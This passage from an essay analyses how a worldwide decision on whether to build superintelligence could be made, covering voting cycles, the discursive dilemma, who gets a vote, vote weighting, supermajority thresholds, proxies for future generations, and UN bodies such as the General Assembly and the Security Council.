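This is good evidence against expecting a cycle, but parties differ from policies. Barbaro and Kurella suggest that a few familiar political divisions, or only one, shape how people rank parties. Voters around the world share no such divisions over superintelligence. If a ballot also combined several questions, such as when to build it, who would own it and who would benefit, then in theory a Condorcet winner would exist only if opinions were balanced in a way that Barbaro and Kurella call highly unlikely in a large election.

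Brexit is a closer comparison because people were choosing between policies. Before the referendum, the London School of Economics (LSE) blog post *What do the people really want* (2016) described a possible cycle. If a majority chose Leave over Remain, another majority would probably prefer a looser relationship like Norway's to a complete break, yet a third majority would have preferred Remain to the Norwegian option. LSE (January 2019) reported that many polls pointed to a cycle among the negotiated deal, no deal and remaining.

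That March, MPs voted separately on eight proposals and rejected them all. The closest vote was on a customs union, which lost by 272 to 264. Offsetting Behaviour (2019), an economics blog, denied that this was a cycle, because every proposal had lost to the status quo of leaving without a deal on 12 April. But that option was also one of the eight, and it lost by 400 to 160. MPs who rejected a proposal did not necessarily prefer the default to it, since they could have been holding out for something else.

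The economists Toke Aidt, Jagjit Chadha and Hamid Sabourian had argued a month earlier that there probably was a plan that could beat every other. According to the University of Cambridge Faculty of Economics, they rejected the common view that Parliament's failed votes proved there was none. If they were right, the main problem was how MPs voted. A world assembly could make the same mistake. If everyone in the example votes yes only to their first choice, all four options fail, including the conditional permission that would beat each of the others in a direct vote.

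### When majorities accept the reasons but reject the conclusion

An assembly might try to avoid these problems by voting on the reasons for a decision. Suppose everyone agrees that humanity should build superintelligence if, and only if, it can be made safe and the benefits would then justify it. Three equal groups answer as follows:

| | It can be made safe | The benefits justify it | Build it |
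|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group B | Yes | No | No |
| Group C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two thirds of an assembly can accept each reason for building superintelligence while two thirds reject building it. The philosopher Philip Pettit called this the discursive dilemma, after legal scholars had noticed the same problem in courts with several judges. If the assembly votes on the reasons and follows the result, it must build. If it votes directly on building, it must not. Someone who wants superintelligence could therefore get it by persuading the assembly to vote on the reasons.

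Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, for questions linked like these, no method of combining the answers can simultaneously accept every consistent set of individual opinions, always give consistent and complete answers, treat all voters equally, and treat every question in the same way. An assembly can avoid the problem by giving up the last requirement, for example by letting the answers about reasons take priority.

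The dilemma matters most for conditional permission, because a treaty would probably list several conditions and require a separate vote on each. Suppose there are five conditions, and each fifth of the electorate thinks a different one has not been met. Then 80% of voters think any given condition has been met, enough for even a three-quarters supermajority. The treaty would permit superintelligence even though every voter thought it should still be forbidden. A final vote on whether to lift the ban would prevent this, but it would also let voters block superintelligence after agreeing that every condition had been met.

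There is still a case for voting separately on factual questions such as safety. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 people each have a 55% chance of being right and judge independently, their majority will be right about 84% of the time, and a larger group will do better still. But if each person has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 16% of the time, and a larger group will do even worse. And if millions of voters all follow the same few experts, their majority is only about as reliable as those experts.

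### Social choice and AI

Computer scientists have begun to apply this theory to AI, mostly to decide how systems should behave once someone has chosen to build them. One line of research treats alignment, the task of making AI act as people intend, as a problem of combining many people's preferences. Some researchers train neural networks to produce new voting rules. Such a rule may work well for the preferences people usually have, but if it combines individual rankings into a collective one, Arrow's theorem still applies.

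*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) goes through the development of an AI system stage by stage, from collecting data to adjusting the finished product, and identifies where the people the system affects could share in the decisions. The first stage, before collecting any data, is to decide whether anyone should develop the system for a given use at all, and the paper allows that the answer may be no.

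Treating that stage as a yes-or-no question about one system would avoid Arrow's problem, since there would be only two options. But for superintelligence, "no" could mean a delay, a conditional halt or a permanent ban, and voters in the 40/35/25 split would disagree about which. Bachmann and colleagues do not propose institutions to make these decisions. They also think that some people's preferences may deserve more weight than others' at different stages, and that these weights should be set democratically, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advisers. People would then have to agree on who sits on the council before it could set the weights.

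## Thresholds and voting weights for a global decision

Before a vote on superintelligence, someone has to settle who may take part. In *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025), a democratic process starts from a remit, which is the question to decide, and a constituent population. People can't choose that population by voting, because they would first have to agree on who could vote on it, and so on without end. Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

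### Who gets a vote

Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* sets out three proposed principles for who gets a say in a decision. The all-affected principle includes everyone the decision affects, the all-subjected principle includes everyone who must obey the result, and the affinity principle includes people who share a nation, society or culture.

Suppose the United States lets its companies build superintelligence. Under the affinity principle, that decision belongs to Americans. The all-subjected principle arguably gives the same answer, since the permission doesn't order anyone abroad to do anything. But a worldwide ban would bind people everywhere, so the all-subjected principle would require a global vote to ban superintelligence and only a national vote to allow it. The all-affected principle requires a global vote for either decision.

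Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, use a Neal Stephenson novel to illustrate the appeal of the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In the novel, a Texan billionaire cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. Some countries gain and others get worse storms, but people outside the United States have no legal way to stop him. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought the principle was probably the best available, though he also saw that it could extend voting rights across borders. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to vote in US elections.

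Taken narrowly, the all-affected principle is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who votes. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011) avoids this by including everyone who would probably be affected by any possible outcome of any possible agenda. That means nearly everybody, so the result is a single worldwide electorate voting on everything. Goodin concedes that this may be politically impossible, and even undesirable while people care so little about distant strangers.

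Goodin's *Proximity Principle, Adieu* rejects the usual reply that people should decide things with those who live near them. It argues that living nearby mattered only because neighbours dealt with each other more often, more deeply and more predictably than with outsiders, which is no longer reliably true. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* raises a sharper objection. It accepts that Goodin's reading of the all-affected principle is the only coherent one, but points out that this reading defeats the principle's purpose, which was to draw boundaries between electorates. This hardly matters for superintelligence, because extinction would affect everyone. A worldwide vote on this one question also wouldn't oblige anyone to hold one on, for example, Portugal's schools. Miller's *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* argues that people have to settle two questions together: who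 votes, and which issues they vote on.

If being affected earns people a vote, those with more at stake could claim a larger one. Angell and Huseby (2020) defend this view in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*. They imagine three people voting on three proposals, each of which matters enormously to a different person and slightly to the other two. The other two defeat every proposal if votes are equal, but if votes are proportional to stakes, each person gets the result that matters most to them. Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would instead give everyone the same total voting power to spread across issues as they like, while Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey would give more weight to people who are worse off.

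It would be hard to weight votes by each person's stake in superintelligence without first settling the argument about it. A healthy 20-year-old has more years to lose from extinction than a dying 80-year-old, who may have more to gain from a medical breakthrough. How much more weight either should get depends on how likely extinction and the breakthrough are, which is what the voters disagree about. Equal votes at least don't require anyone to estimate those probabilities before the vote.

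### States, people and money

No institution runs worldwide elections, so governments would probably cast the votes. Under Article 18 of the United Nations Charter, each member of the General Assembly has one vote, and decisions on important questions need a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

If all 193 UN members vote, a two-thirds majority is 129. The 129 least populous members have 727 million people, according to the UN projections for 2026 listed by Worldometer. That is 8.8% of the world population of 8.3 billion given in *All countries*, a table from INED, the French demographic institute. These states could pass a decision against governments representing nine tenths of humanity. The 65 least populous could block one with only 78 million people between them, fewer than Germany has. Such coalitions are extreme cases, since states as different as Haiti, Singapore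 and Switzerland have little reason to vote together.

Weighting votes by population shifts power to a few large states. India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil hold just over half the world's people, and the 18 most populous states hold two thirds. If those 18 agreed, they could pass a two-thirds vote regardless of how the other 175 members voted. India and China together have 34.8% of the world's people, enough to block any such vote.

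Weighting governments' votes by population is still not one person, one vote, because each government casts its whole country's weight. A motion could pass with the support of about a quarter of humanity if a bare majority in each of the seven largest countries backed it. A worldwide referendum would avoid that if every government allowed an honest ballot.

In 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed a weight between these two. He assumed that people vote as if by tossing a coin and that each country's delegate follows the national majority. In a country of *N* voters, the chance that one person's vote decides the national result is then about √(2/(π*N*)). That is roughly 1 in 1,250 with a million voters and 1 in 40,000 with a billion, which is about 32 times smaller. The larger country's delegate should therefore have about 32 times the weight, so that people in both countries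 have equal influence on the final result. India has 1,028 times as many people as Timor-Leste and would get about 32 times its weight.

Under this rule, the 129 least populous states would hold about 31% of the weight, not quite enough to block a two-thirds vote. A coalition of the most populous states would need about 60 members to carry one. The rule's weak point is its assumption that people vote independently, as if each tossed a coin. People in the same country share news, parties and fears, so their votes tend to move together. The more they do, the stronger the case for making weights more proportional to population.

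The International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble, weights its members' votes mainly by the size and openness of their economies. The most important decisions need 85% of the votes, so the United States, which has about 16.5%, can block them alone.

| Share of votes | One state, one vote | Population | Square root | IMF (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.5% | 17.8% | 4.6% | 2.6% |
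| China | 0.5% | 17.0% | 4.5% | 6.1% |
| United States | 0.5% | 4.2% | 2.2% | 16.5% |
| Tuvalu | 0.5% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

Economic weights favour the states most able to build superintelligence, which makes those states more likely to accept the result. They also leave most of the people affected with very little say. For example, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a plan for a joint project to build AI that can do essentially all human work, and then superintelligence, with votes allocated by investment. The United States would get 52% of the votes and eight other founding members would share 15%, so countries with about 9% of the world's people would hold 67% of the votes.

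Most decisions in the project need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and whether to release it, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Whether to build superintelligence is not on the list of major decisions, because the project exists to build it. Forethought concedes that the membership is unrepresentative and unjust to most of humanity, but doubts that anything fairer is feasible.

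### Requiring two majorities at once

Other schemes require more than one kind of majority. Most European Union laws need the support of at least 55% of member states, containing at least 65% of the EU's population. A proposal by WFM-Canada (2017), a world-federalist group, would make some General Assembly resolutions binding if two thirds of the voting members approved them and the approving members contained a suggested minimum of half the world's people.

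A double majority prevents either the 129 smallest states or the 18 largest from deciding for everyone else, but it also lets small states or large ones block a resolution. Under the WFM-Canada rule, the 65 smallest states could do so, and so could the seven largest.

The peace campaigner Richard Hudson proposed adding a third majority, by contributions to the UN budget. According to *Binding Triad*, an encyclopedia entry on his scheme, the states that had ratified the treaty banning nuclear tests by 2024 met all three conditions, with about 91% of UN members, 51.8% of the world's population and 50.08% of UN dues. Yet the treaty was not in force, because its terms require ratification by 44 named states, including several nuclear powers that had not ratified it. A ban can therefore win all three majorities without the support of the states that matter most to it.

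States would have to adopt any new voting weights under the existing ones. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020) propose amending the UN Charter to weight Assembly votes by three variables, including population and the size of each economy. Under the rules set out in the U.S. Senate hearing record *United Nations Charter Amendments*, two thirds of the Assembly must approve an amendment, and two thirds of the members, including every permanent member of the Security Council, must then ratify it. The 65 smallest states, which would lose most from population weights, could therefore use their equal votes to block the change.

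### How high to set the bar

In 1962 the American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained the choice of a threshold as a trade-off between the harm people expect to suffer when others overrule them and the time and effort needed to reach a decision. The expected harm falls as the required share of votes rises, and disappears under unanimity. The time and effort rise with the required share, steeply near unanimity, because the last few holdouts can demand almost anything for their votes. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two, so it is higher when a wrong decision could do more harm.

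Critics objected that unanimity protects people only from unwanted action. A patient who dies because one government vetoed a cure has also been harmed by a collective choice. In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae counted both kinds of harm by asking which rule someone would choose if they didn't know how they or anyone else would vote and wanted to lose as rarely as possible. He argued that they would choose simple majority, and Michael Taylor proved this the same year.

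In a group of five where each person independently has an equal chance of voting yes or no, a given member disagrees with the result 31% of the time when a motion needs three yes votes, 38% when it needs four and 47% when it needs all five. A higher threshold makes motions the member opposes less likely to pass, but makes motions they support much more likely to fail.

Suppose an opponent loses *L* times as much when a motion passes as a supporter loses when it fails. The total loss is then smallest if the motion passes only when the share in favour exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). This threshold is one half if the two losses are equal (*L* = 1), two thirds if *L* is 2, three quarters if *L* is 3, and 90% if *L* is 9. A two-thirds rule for building superintelligence therefore makes sense if building it by mistake is twice as bad as waiting by mistake.

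The formula fits disputes over interests better than disputes over danger. If superintelligence killed everyone, its supporters would die too, so their votes reflect their beliefs about the risk rather than what they stand to gain. A high threshold then works more like a jury's standard of proof. The argument for it is that a belief held by 51% of voters is weak grounds for an act that could kill the other 49%.

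Irreversibility is another reason for caution, because supporters of an irreversible step need to win only once. Suppose the world votes every year on whether to build, and each vote has a 10% chance of wrongly saying yes. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one wrong yes is 88%. If a higher threshold cut the yearly chance to 1%, the chance over 20 years would be 18%. These figures overstate the danger because they treat each vote as independent, when most people would vote the same way from one year to the next. Under the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure*, the General Assembly needs a two-thirds majority to reconsider a proposal at the same session, but supporters can try again at a later one.

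Goodin also favours supermajorities for "big decisions" such as amending a constitution. But he points out that democracies sometimes benefit from letting a minority act, for instance by forcing legislators to vote on the record. A global assembly could combine the two by letting a third of its members demand a safety review but not decide its outcome.

### What a high bar costs

A high enough threshold also makes majority cycles impossible. A three-way cycle has three links, such as a majority preference for build over delay, and a voter with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of them. Average support across the three links therefore can't exceed two thirds, so a threshold above two thirds rules out the cycle. With four options, each voter can agree with at most three of the four links in the longest cycle, so the limit is three quarters. In general, with *m* options, cycles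 are impossible if one option needs a share above (*m* − 1)/*m* to replace another.

This guarantee holds for any set of rankings. Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff showed in 1988 that a 64% threshold is enough, however many options there are, if voters prefer policies closer to their own favourite and those favourites cluster around a middle without forming separate camps. Opinion on superintelligence may not meet these conditions.

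The two-thirds rule removes cycles by letting fewer motions pass. In the 40/35/25 example, 65% prefer building to delay and 60% prefer a permanent ban to building, so neither majority reaches two thirds. If building or delay is the default, it stays in place, even though a majority prefers another option. A permanent ban is the only default that would be replaced, because 75% prefer delay.

Conditional permission, added as a fourth option, beat each of the others in a direct vote, with 60%, 65% and 75% of the vote. This electorate therefore has no cycle at the top, but a bar meant to rule out cycles among four options must be above three quarters, and none of those majorities exceeds it. Whichever policy was already in force would stay in force, even a permanent ban that three quarters of voters wanted to replace.

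How officials count people who don't take a side can matter as much as the threshold itself. In the Future of Life Institute's February 2026 poll, 69% of likely US voters supported a conditional ban and 9% opposed it. That support would fall short of a three-quarters threshold if officials counted everyone asked, but it would be about 88% if they counted only those who took a side, as the General Assembly does.

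### Whether building and banning need the same bar

Requiring the same high threshold for every motion favours the status quo. At present, those able to build superintelligence are allowed to keep trying, so its supporters don't need to win a vote. A two-thirds rule for building it would have no effect until another vote had halted development. If the vote to halt also needed two thirds, slightly more than a third of voters could block it, and once a halt was in place, the same share could stop it from being lifted.

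The argument for making a halt easier to adopt is that people can reverse it later, though not the deaths that earlier cures might have prevented. But they can reverse it only if its rules allow that. If 51% adopt a ban that only two thirds can lift, any minority of more than a third can keep it in place indefinitely. Under one state, one vote, that minority could represent less than 1% of humanity. The threshold for adopting a ban should therefore depend on how hard the ban is to repeal, and a ban that needs a supermajority to lift should need one to adopt.

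A fixed-term delay avoids that problem because it ends automatically, so a simple majority is easier to justify. But if development may restart when the delay expires, superintelligence could be built without a vote ever meeting the higher threshold for building it. Requiring a vote before any restart would prevent this, but then the delay would no longer have a fixed term.

In the three-option electorate, unequal thresholds alone can determine the outcome. Suppose building is the default, tightening the rules takes a simple majority, and loosening them takes more than two thirds. The 60% who prefer a ban to building can impose one, the 75% who prefer delay to a ban can then replace it, and the 65% who prefer building to delay can't undo the delay. If preferences stay the same but tightening takes more than two thirds and loosening only a simple majority, the 60% can't impose a ban, and building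 continues.

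## Speaking for future generations

All the voting schemes considered so far give votes only to people alive today. But extinction, a lasting ban or a bad transition to superintelligence would determine how far more people in the future live, or whether they live at all. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett, 2023) cites an estimate of 10^14 future people if humanity stays on Earth, about 10,000 for each person now alive. If everyone a decision affects should have a say in it, even a worldwide referendum would exclude nearly all of them.

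The usual way to represent people who are not yet born is through a proxy, a living person or office that speaks for them. A proxy needs to know whether those people have a stake in the decision and which option would serve them.

### Whether anyone not yet born can be harmed

Distance in time is not what makes it difficult to speak for future generations. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, imagines someone leaving broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. That person has harmed the child, even though the child did not exist when the glass was left. Parfit also rejects the economists' habit of giving later harms less weight. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year would matter more than a billion deaths 500 years from now.

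The harder problem is that large decisions change who is born. A child conceived a month earlier or later would have come from a different egg and sperm, and so would have been a different child. A major policy changes whom people meet and when they have children, so after a century or two nobody alive would have existed if a different policy had been chosen. Parfit asks how many people now living would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars.

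Superintelligence would presumably change lives at least as much as cars did, and so change which people are born. Suppose the world bans it forever, and the people of 2300 are poorer and sicker than people would have been with a safe superintelligence. The ban has not made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Developers who built superintelligence too early and left behind a damaged world could make the same excuse to the people born into it, as long as those people's lives were still worth living.

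Parfit rejected the excuse. He proposed that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome in which people are worse off is worse. By this principle, the damaged world is the worse outcome, but the principle doesn't cover extinction, which changes how many people live.

Philosophers disagree about whether failing to create people is bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes Jan Narveson's view that morality favours "making people happy" but is neutral about "making happy people". On that view, extinction is bad for the people it kills, and the generations never born add nothing to the loss. Total utilitarians, who want the largest sum of well-being, think those generations are most of the loss.

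Many people also believe that it is wrong to have a child who would be miserable, but not wrong to choose not to have one who would be happy. Someone who applies this belief to superintelligence may fear a future full of suffering more than extinction, since people who are never born cannot be victims.

One reply to Parfit uses probabilities. Before a decision, any particular future person has roughly the same tiny chance of being born under every option, but if they were born, their life would go better under the better policy. If this argument works, a proxy can say that a bad policy harms future people. Critics doubt that it works, and even if it does, it gives no reason to bring anyone into existence.

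### When future people outvote the living

In Roussos and Bowman's collection *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021), the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius works out what would happen if every possible future person had a perfect proxy, which he calls a guardian angel. Each angel votes for whatever is best for its person. All votes, including those of the living, are weighted by how much each person has at stake.

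Suppose people must choose between building superintelligence now, with a 10% risk of extinction, and waiting a century until it is safe. Everyone alive today has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If the world builds now and survives, ten people will later be born for each person alive today. If it waits, ten different people will be born instead. All of these later people would live for 1,400 years.

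| Voters | Expected years if the world builds now | Expected years if it waits | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 living person | 1,260 | 40 | 1,220 for building |
| 10 people born only if it builds | 12,600 | 0 | 12,600 for building |
| 10 people born only if it waits | 0 | 14,000 | 14,000 for waiting |

Waiting wins 14,000 to 13,820, although every living person voted to build. If each future group had eight people instead of ten, building would win. If each had 10,000, the living would hold about 0.005% of the total weight.

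All this assumes that existing can be better for a person than never existing. If it can't, the angels have nothing at stake and abstain, and the living choose to build by 1,220 to nothing. Arrhenius expects the living to "rule the world" in that case, because most future people would exist under only one of the options. The result also depends on how the votes are weighted. If every vote counted equally, the two groups of angels would cancel out and the living would again decide.

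Weighted angels rank futures by total well-being, so they would prefer an enormous population with lives barely worth living to a smaller, flourishing one. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius notes that someone could take this as refuting the voting scheme or as a new reason to accept the repugnant conclusion.

The number of future people is disputed. Schmidt and Barrett report that estimates rise to between 10^18 and 10^45 if they include even a small chance that people settle other stars or that future minds are digital. An assembly that weighted proxies' votes by how many future people they represent would first have to decide whether digital minds count, which is part of the dispute over superintelligence.

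### What future people would want

Bostrom (2003) calculates in *Astronomical Waste* that, for a total utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth delaying space settlement by over 10 million years. If humanity could settle the surrounding galaxies, each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. But because those galaxies will last for billions of years, that loss is a tiny fraction of what they offer, whereas extinction would waste all of it.

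This favours a long delay, but not a permanent ban. For Bostrom, anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential is an existential catastrophe. If people could never settle the galaxies without superintelligence, a permanent ban would be one.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) likens building superintelligence to risky surgery and counts only people now alive. He uses figures of 40 remaining years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if people survive. If the choice is between building immediately and never building, building increases their expected years of life whenever the risk of extinction is below about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth roughly 40 years.

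He also calculates how long they should wait if safety improves. If the risk is 20% today and falls by a fifth each year, then by his simplest formula the living should wait a little over three years and build while the risk is still almost 10%. Under the same assumptions, the exchange rate from his 2003 paper gives a best delay of about 79 years, by which time the risk would be below one in 200 million and nearly everyone who took part in the decision would be dead.

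Even that longer figure depends on how dangerous the world is without superintelligence. If other threats carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence would end them, the best delay for future generations would fall from 79 years to about 17. Schmidt and Barrett add that preventing extinction now achieves less in the long run if the yearly risk stays high afterwards. A proxy would therefore have to take a position in the factual dispute that divided the forecasters so sharply.

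Bostrom does not claim that his 2026 calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* settles policy. In the paper's online discussion, a reply defending it likens the interests of the living to one "caucus" in a "moral parliament". In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the case for speeding up "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's model gives older people the most reason to hurry, but Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

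A long delay could also harm later generations. Bostrom points out that if those in charge are always healthy and comfortable, each new group may prefer to leave the launch to the next, so the pause might never end. Enforcing the pause might also require controls that push the world towards totalitarian rule, which people born centuries later would have to live under.

### How proxies have worked

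Several governments have appointed someone to speak for future generations, mostly on the environment and public spending.

Wales created a Future Generations Commissioner under a 2015 law. The commissioner reviews how public bodies plan for the long term and makes recommendations, which those bodies must follow unless they have a good reason not to or find another way to meet the aim. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. She had no power to block it, but the Welsh government abandoned it in 2019. The First Minister cited the cost and the damage to the environment, so it is hard to tell how much her opposition mattered.

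Hungary's commissioner had stronger powers. Sándor Fülöp, whom parliament elected in 2008, could investigate complaints, demand documents and take legal action against projects that threatened the environment. He could delay a project this way, but he could not veto legislation. A reorganisation in 2012 merged his office into a general ombudsman's and left a deputy with fewer powers.

In Israel, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham held a similar post in parliament from 2001 to 2006. He could demand information and comment on bills in a dozen policy areas. Committees had to give him reasonable time to prepare his opinion, and the prospect of delaying a bill gave him some leverage. Parliament did not replace him when his term ended and abolished the post in 2010.

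According to a comment on the forum post *Representing future generations in the political process*, governments have tended to repeal strong institutions of this kind very quickly. The Hungarian and Israeli cases fit this pattern, while the weaker Welsh office has survived. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a powerful proxy for future generations may not outlast the governments it obstructs.

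The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues tried a different approach, called Future Design, in which ordinary people play the part of future generations. In a laboratory experiment published in 2017, groups of three chose between a larger payment for themselves and a smaller one that left more for the groups after them. Only 28% of ordinary groups chose the smaller payment, compared with 60% of groups in which one member was assigned to speak for the later groups.

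The researchers also worked with the town of Yahaba in northern Japan. Some groups of residents planned the town's future as themselves, while others imagined that they were living in 2060. The groups imagining 2060 put more weight on long-term projects, and many of their ideas made it into the joint plan that the groups negotiated. They had no formal power over the town's decisions.

These results suggest that merely having someone speak for future generations can change what people choose. But in the laboratory, everyone knew which option was better for the later groups because the experimenters had fixed the payments. Someone imagining life in 2150 could as easily thank people today for building superintelligence as for banning it.

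UN members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024, as an annex to their Pact for the Future. They promised to take later generations into account, but the declaration is not binding and gives nobody a veto. They also took note of the Secretary-General's proposal for a special envoy, who could speak for future generations but would have no veto either. The General Assembly is to review progress at a high-level meeting during the session that begins in September 2028.

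### A voice, a vote, a veto or a delay

Future people cannot choose or dismiss their proxy. *Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes ways around this. A court or an international body could recognise the proxy instead, or young people could represent the unborn because their interests overlap.

The second idea works badly here. By Bostrom's formula, young adults with 60 years left to live should wait about five years. That is much closer to the three years that suit the average living person than to the 79 years that might suit the unborn.

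The philosopher Anja Karnein worries that proxies for future generations may use their position to pursue their own aims, since the people they speak for can't contradict them. Both sides of the argument about superintelligence already cite the interests of future people, so whoever appointed the proxy would largely determine the proxy's answer.

This matters least if the proxy can speak but not vote. Campos (2020) argues in *Representing the Future* that nobody can politically represent future people, but that governments can still consider their interests. Requiring governments to answer the proxy in writing, as in Wales, would get them to consider those interests without making a verdict harder to reach.

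A vote would give the proxy some power. *Representation for Future Generations* (2016) discusses Andrew Dobson's plan for legislators who represent the future and can propose and vote on laws as other legislators do. Fixing their number of seats would prevent them from overwhelming the present generation's representatives, but it would ignore how many future people there are. Suppose these legislators held 10% of the votes in an assembly with a two-thirds rule. If they all opposed a motion, it would need about 74% of the other votes to pass, and if they all supported it, about 63%. They could therefore help to produce a verdict as well as prevent one. If they reflected the uncertainty about what future people want, they might split evenly and change little.

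Otten argues in *Strong External Representation of Future Generations* that representatives outside the legislature should be able to veto laws that would seriously harm future generations. Like a high voting threshold, this veto would protect whichever policy was already in force. The representatives could block a halt to building superintelligence or, if one were already in place, keep it from ever being lifted.

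A power to delay is milder, because the assembly still makes the final decision. The Norwegian philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli has proposed letting a third of legislators postpone a law until after the next election if they think it could seriously harm future people. If that election were four years away, postponing a ban could give developers time to build superintelligence first. If a halt were already in place, postponing permission to build would do future generations very little harm, but about 240 million people would die in the meantime, some of whom a safe superintelligence might have saved.

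## Which international bodies could decide

Voting weights, thresholds and proxies for future people need an institution to apply them. No international body exists to decide whether anyone may build superintelligence, so governments would have to give the job to an existing body or create a new one. The same four questions apply to any candidate: whether it has a mandate to decide the matter, whether its members include the governments whose companies could build superintelligence, whether it can bind those governments, and whether the losing side would accept its decision.

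### The General Assembly

Under Article 10 of the UN Charter, the UN General Assembly may discuss any matter within the Charter's broad scope, and its 193 members include the United States and China. But apart from internal matters such as the UN's budget, the Assembly can only make recommendations. In 2005 it voted 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, to ask governments to prohibit any human cloning that violates human dignity. Britain voted against and went on allowing scientists to clone embryos for research.

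The Assembly can also call a conference to write a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it. Such a conference adopted a ban on nuclear weapons in 2017 with 122 votes in favour, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. States with no prospect of building a weapon give up little by banning it, and most of the Assembly's members are in a similar position with superintelligence.

The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that AI came up in 128 of 194 statements at the Assembly's annual week of speeches in September 2026, whereas only five delegations had raised it four years earlier. Secretary-General António Guterres used his farewell address to call for the "responsible pacing" of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it, according to Aguirre. Guterres could not order a slowdown himself, but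 Article 99 allows a Secretary-General to bring a threat to peace before the Security Council, which then decides what to do.

The day before Guterres spoke, a group of leaders issued a joint statement, which is reproduced in full in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, though many accounts refer to 22 countries. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. None of the Security Council's five permanent members was among the original signatories.

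The leaders want companies to test their models before release and give independent evaluators access. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such an institution could tell governments when they needed to make a decision, but the leaders did not ask for it to decide for them. Their text does not mention superintelligence.

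### The Security Council

Only the Security Council can give orders to every government, because Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges all UN members to carry out its decisions. It has 15 members, of whom the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain are permanent. Under Article 39, it must find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression before it can impose sanctions under Article 41 or authorise force under Article 42.

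The UN Security Council could require every state to forbid its companies to build superintelligence. It did something similar in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws against private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But Resolution 1540 did not restrict governments' own weapons, and a ban modeled on it would not restrict government AI projects. Some states also objected in 2004 that the Council's 15 members were legislating for the whole world, and they would object to a ban on superintelligence for the same reason.

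Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a Security Council decision to ban superintelligence would need nine votes, and any permanent member could veto it. The United States or China could therefore block a ban. Either could also veto lifting a ban that had no expiry date, even if the other 14 members thought superintelligence had become safe. The United States and Britain kept sanctions on Iraq in place in this way for over a decade. If the ban expired on a fixed date, any permanent member could block its renewal.

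On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the risk of people losing control of it. France, which held the presidency that month, argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. The Center on International Cooperation explains that this reasoning would bring AI within the Council's remit. The Council has interpreted its remit broadly before, as in 2014, when it declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to peace. If the permanent members wanted to ban superintelligence, they could probably find the legal authority.

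The Council heard from three AI company heads (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face) and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed a system for verifying what models can do and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be aligned, monitored and kept safe. His position is close to conditional permission, but he asked governments for common standards and incident reporting rather than a prohibition.

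The permanent members disagreed about whether there should be international rules. In *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report published by AsiaOne, British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said governments cannot ignore the company heads "because they are right". He wanted a single set of global standards and promised to put the subject at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with new global institutions. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against rival technology blocs and urged countries to promote open-source models. People anywhere could build on such models once they were released, which would make a later halt harder to enforce.

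Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide at national level how to keep AI under human control, and that international dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, China's state news agency. So only France and Britain spoke clearly in favour of common international rules, and neither proposed a ban.

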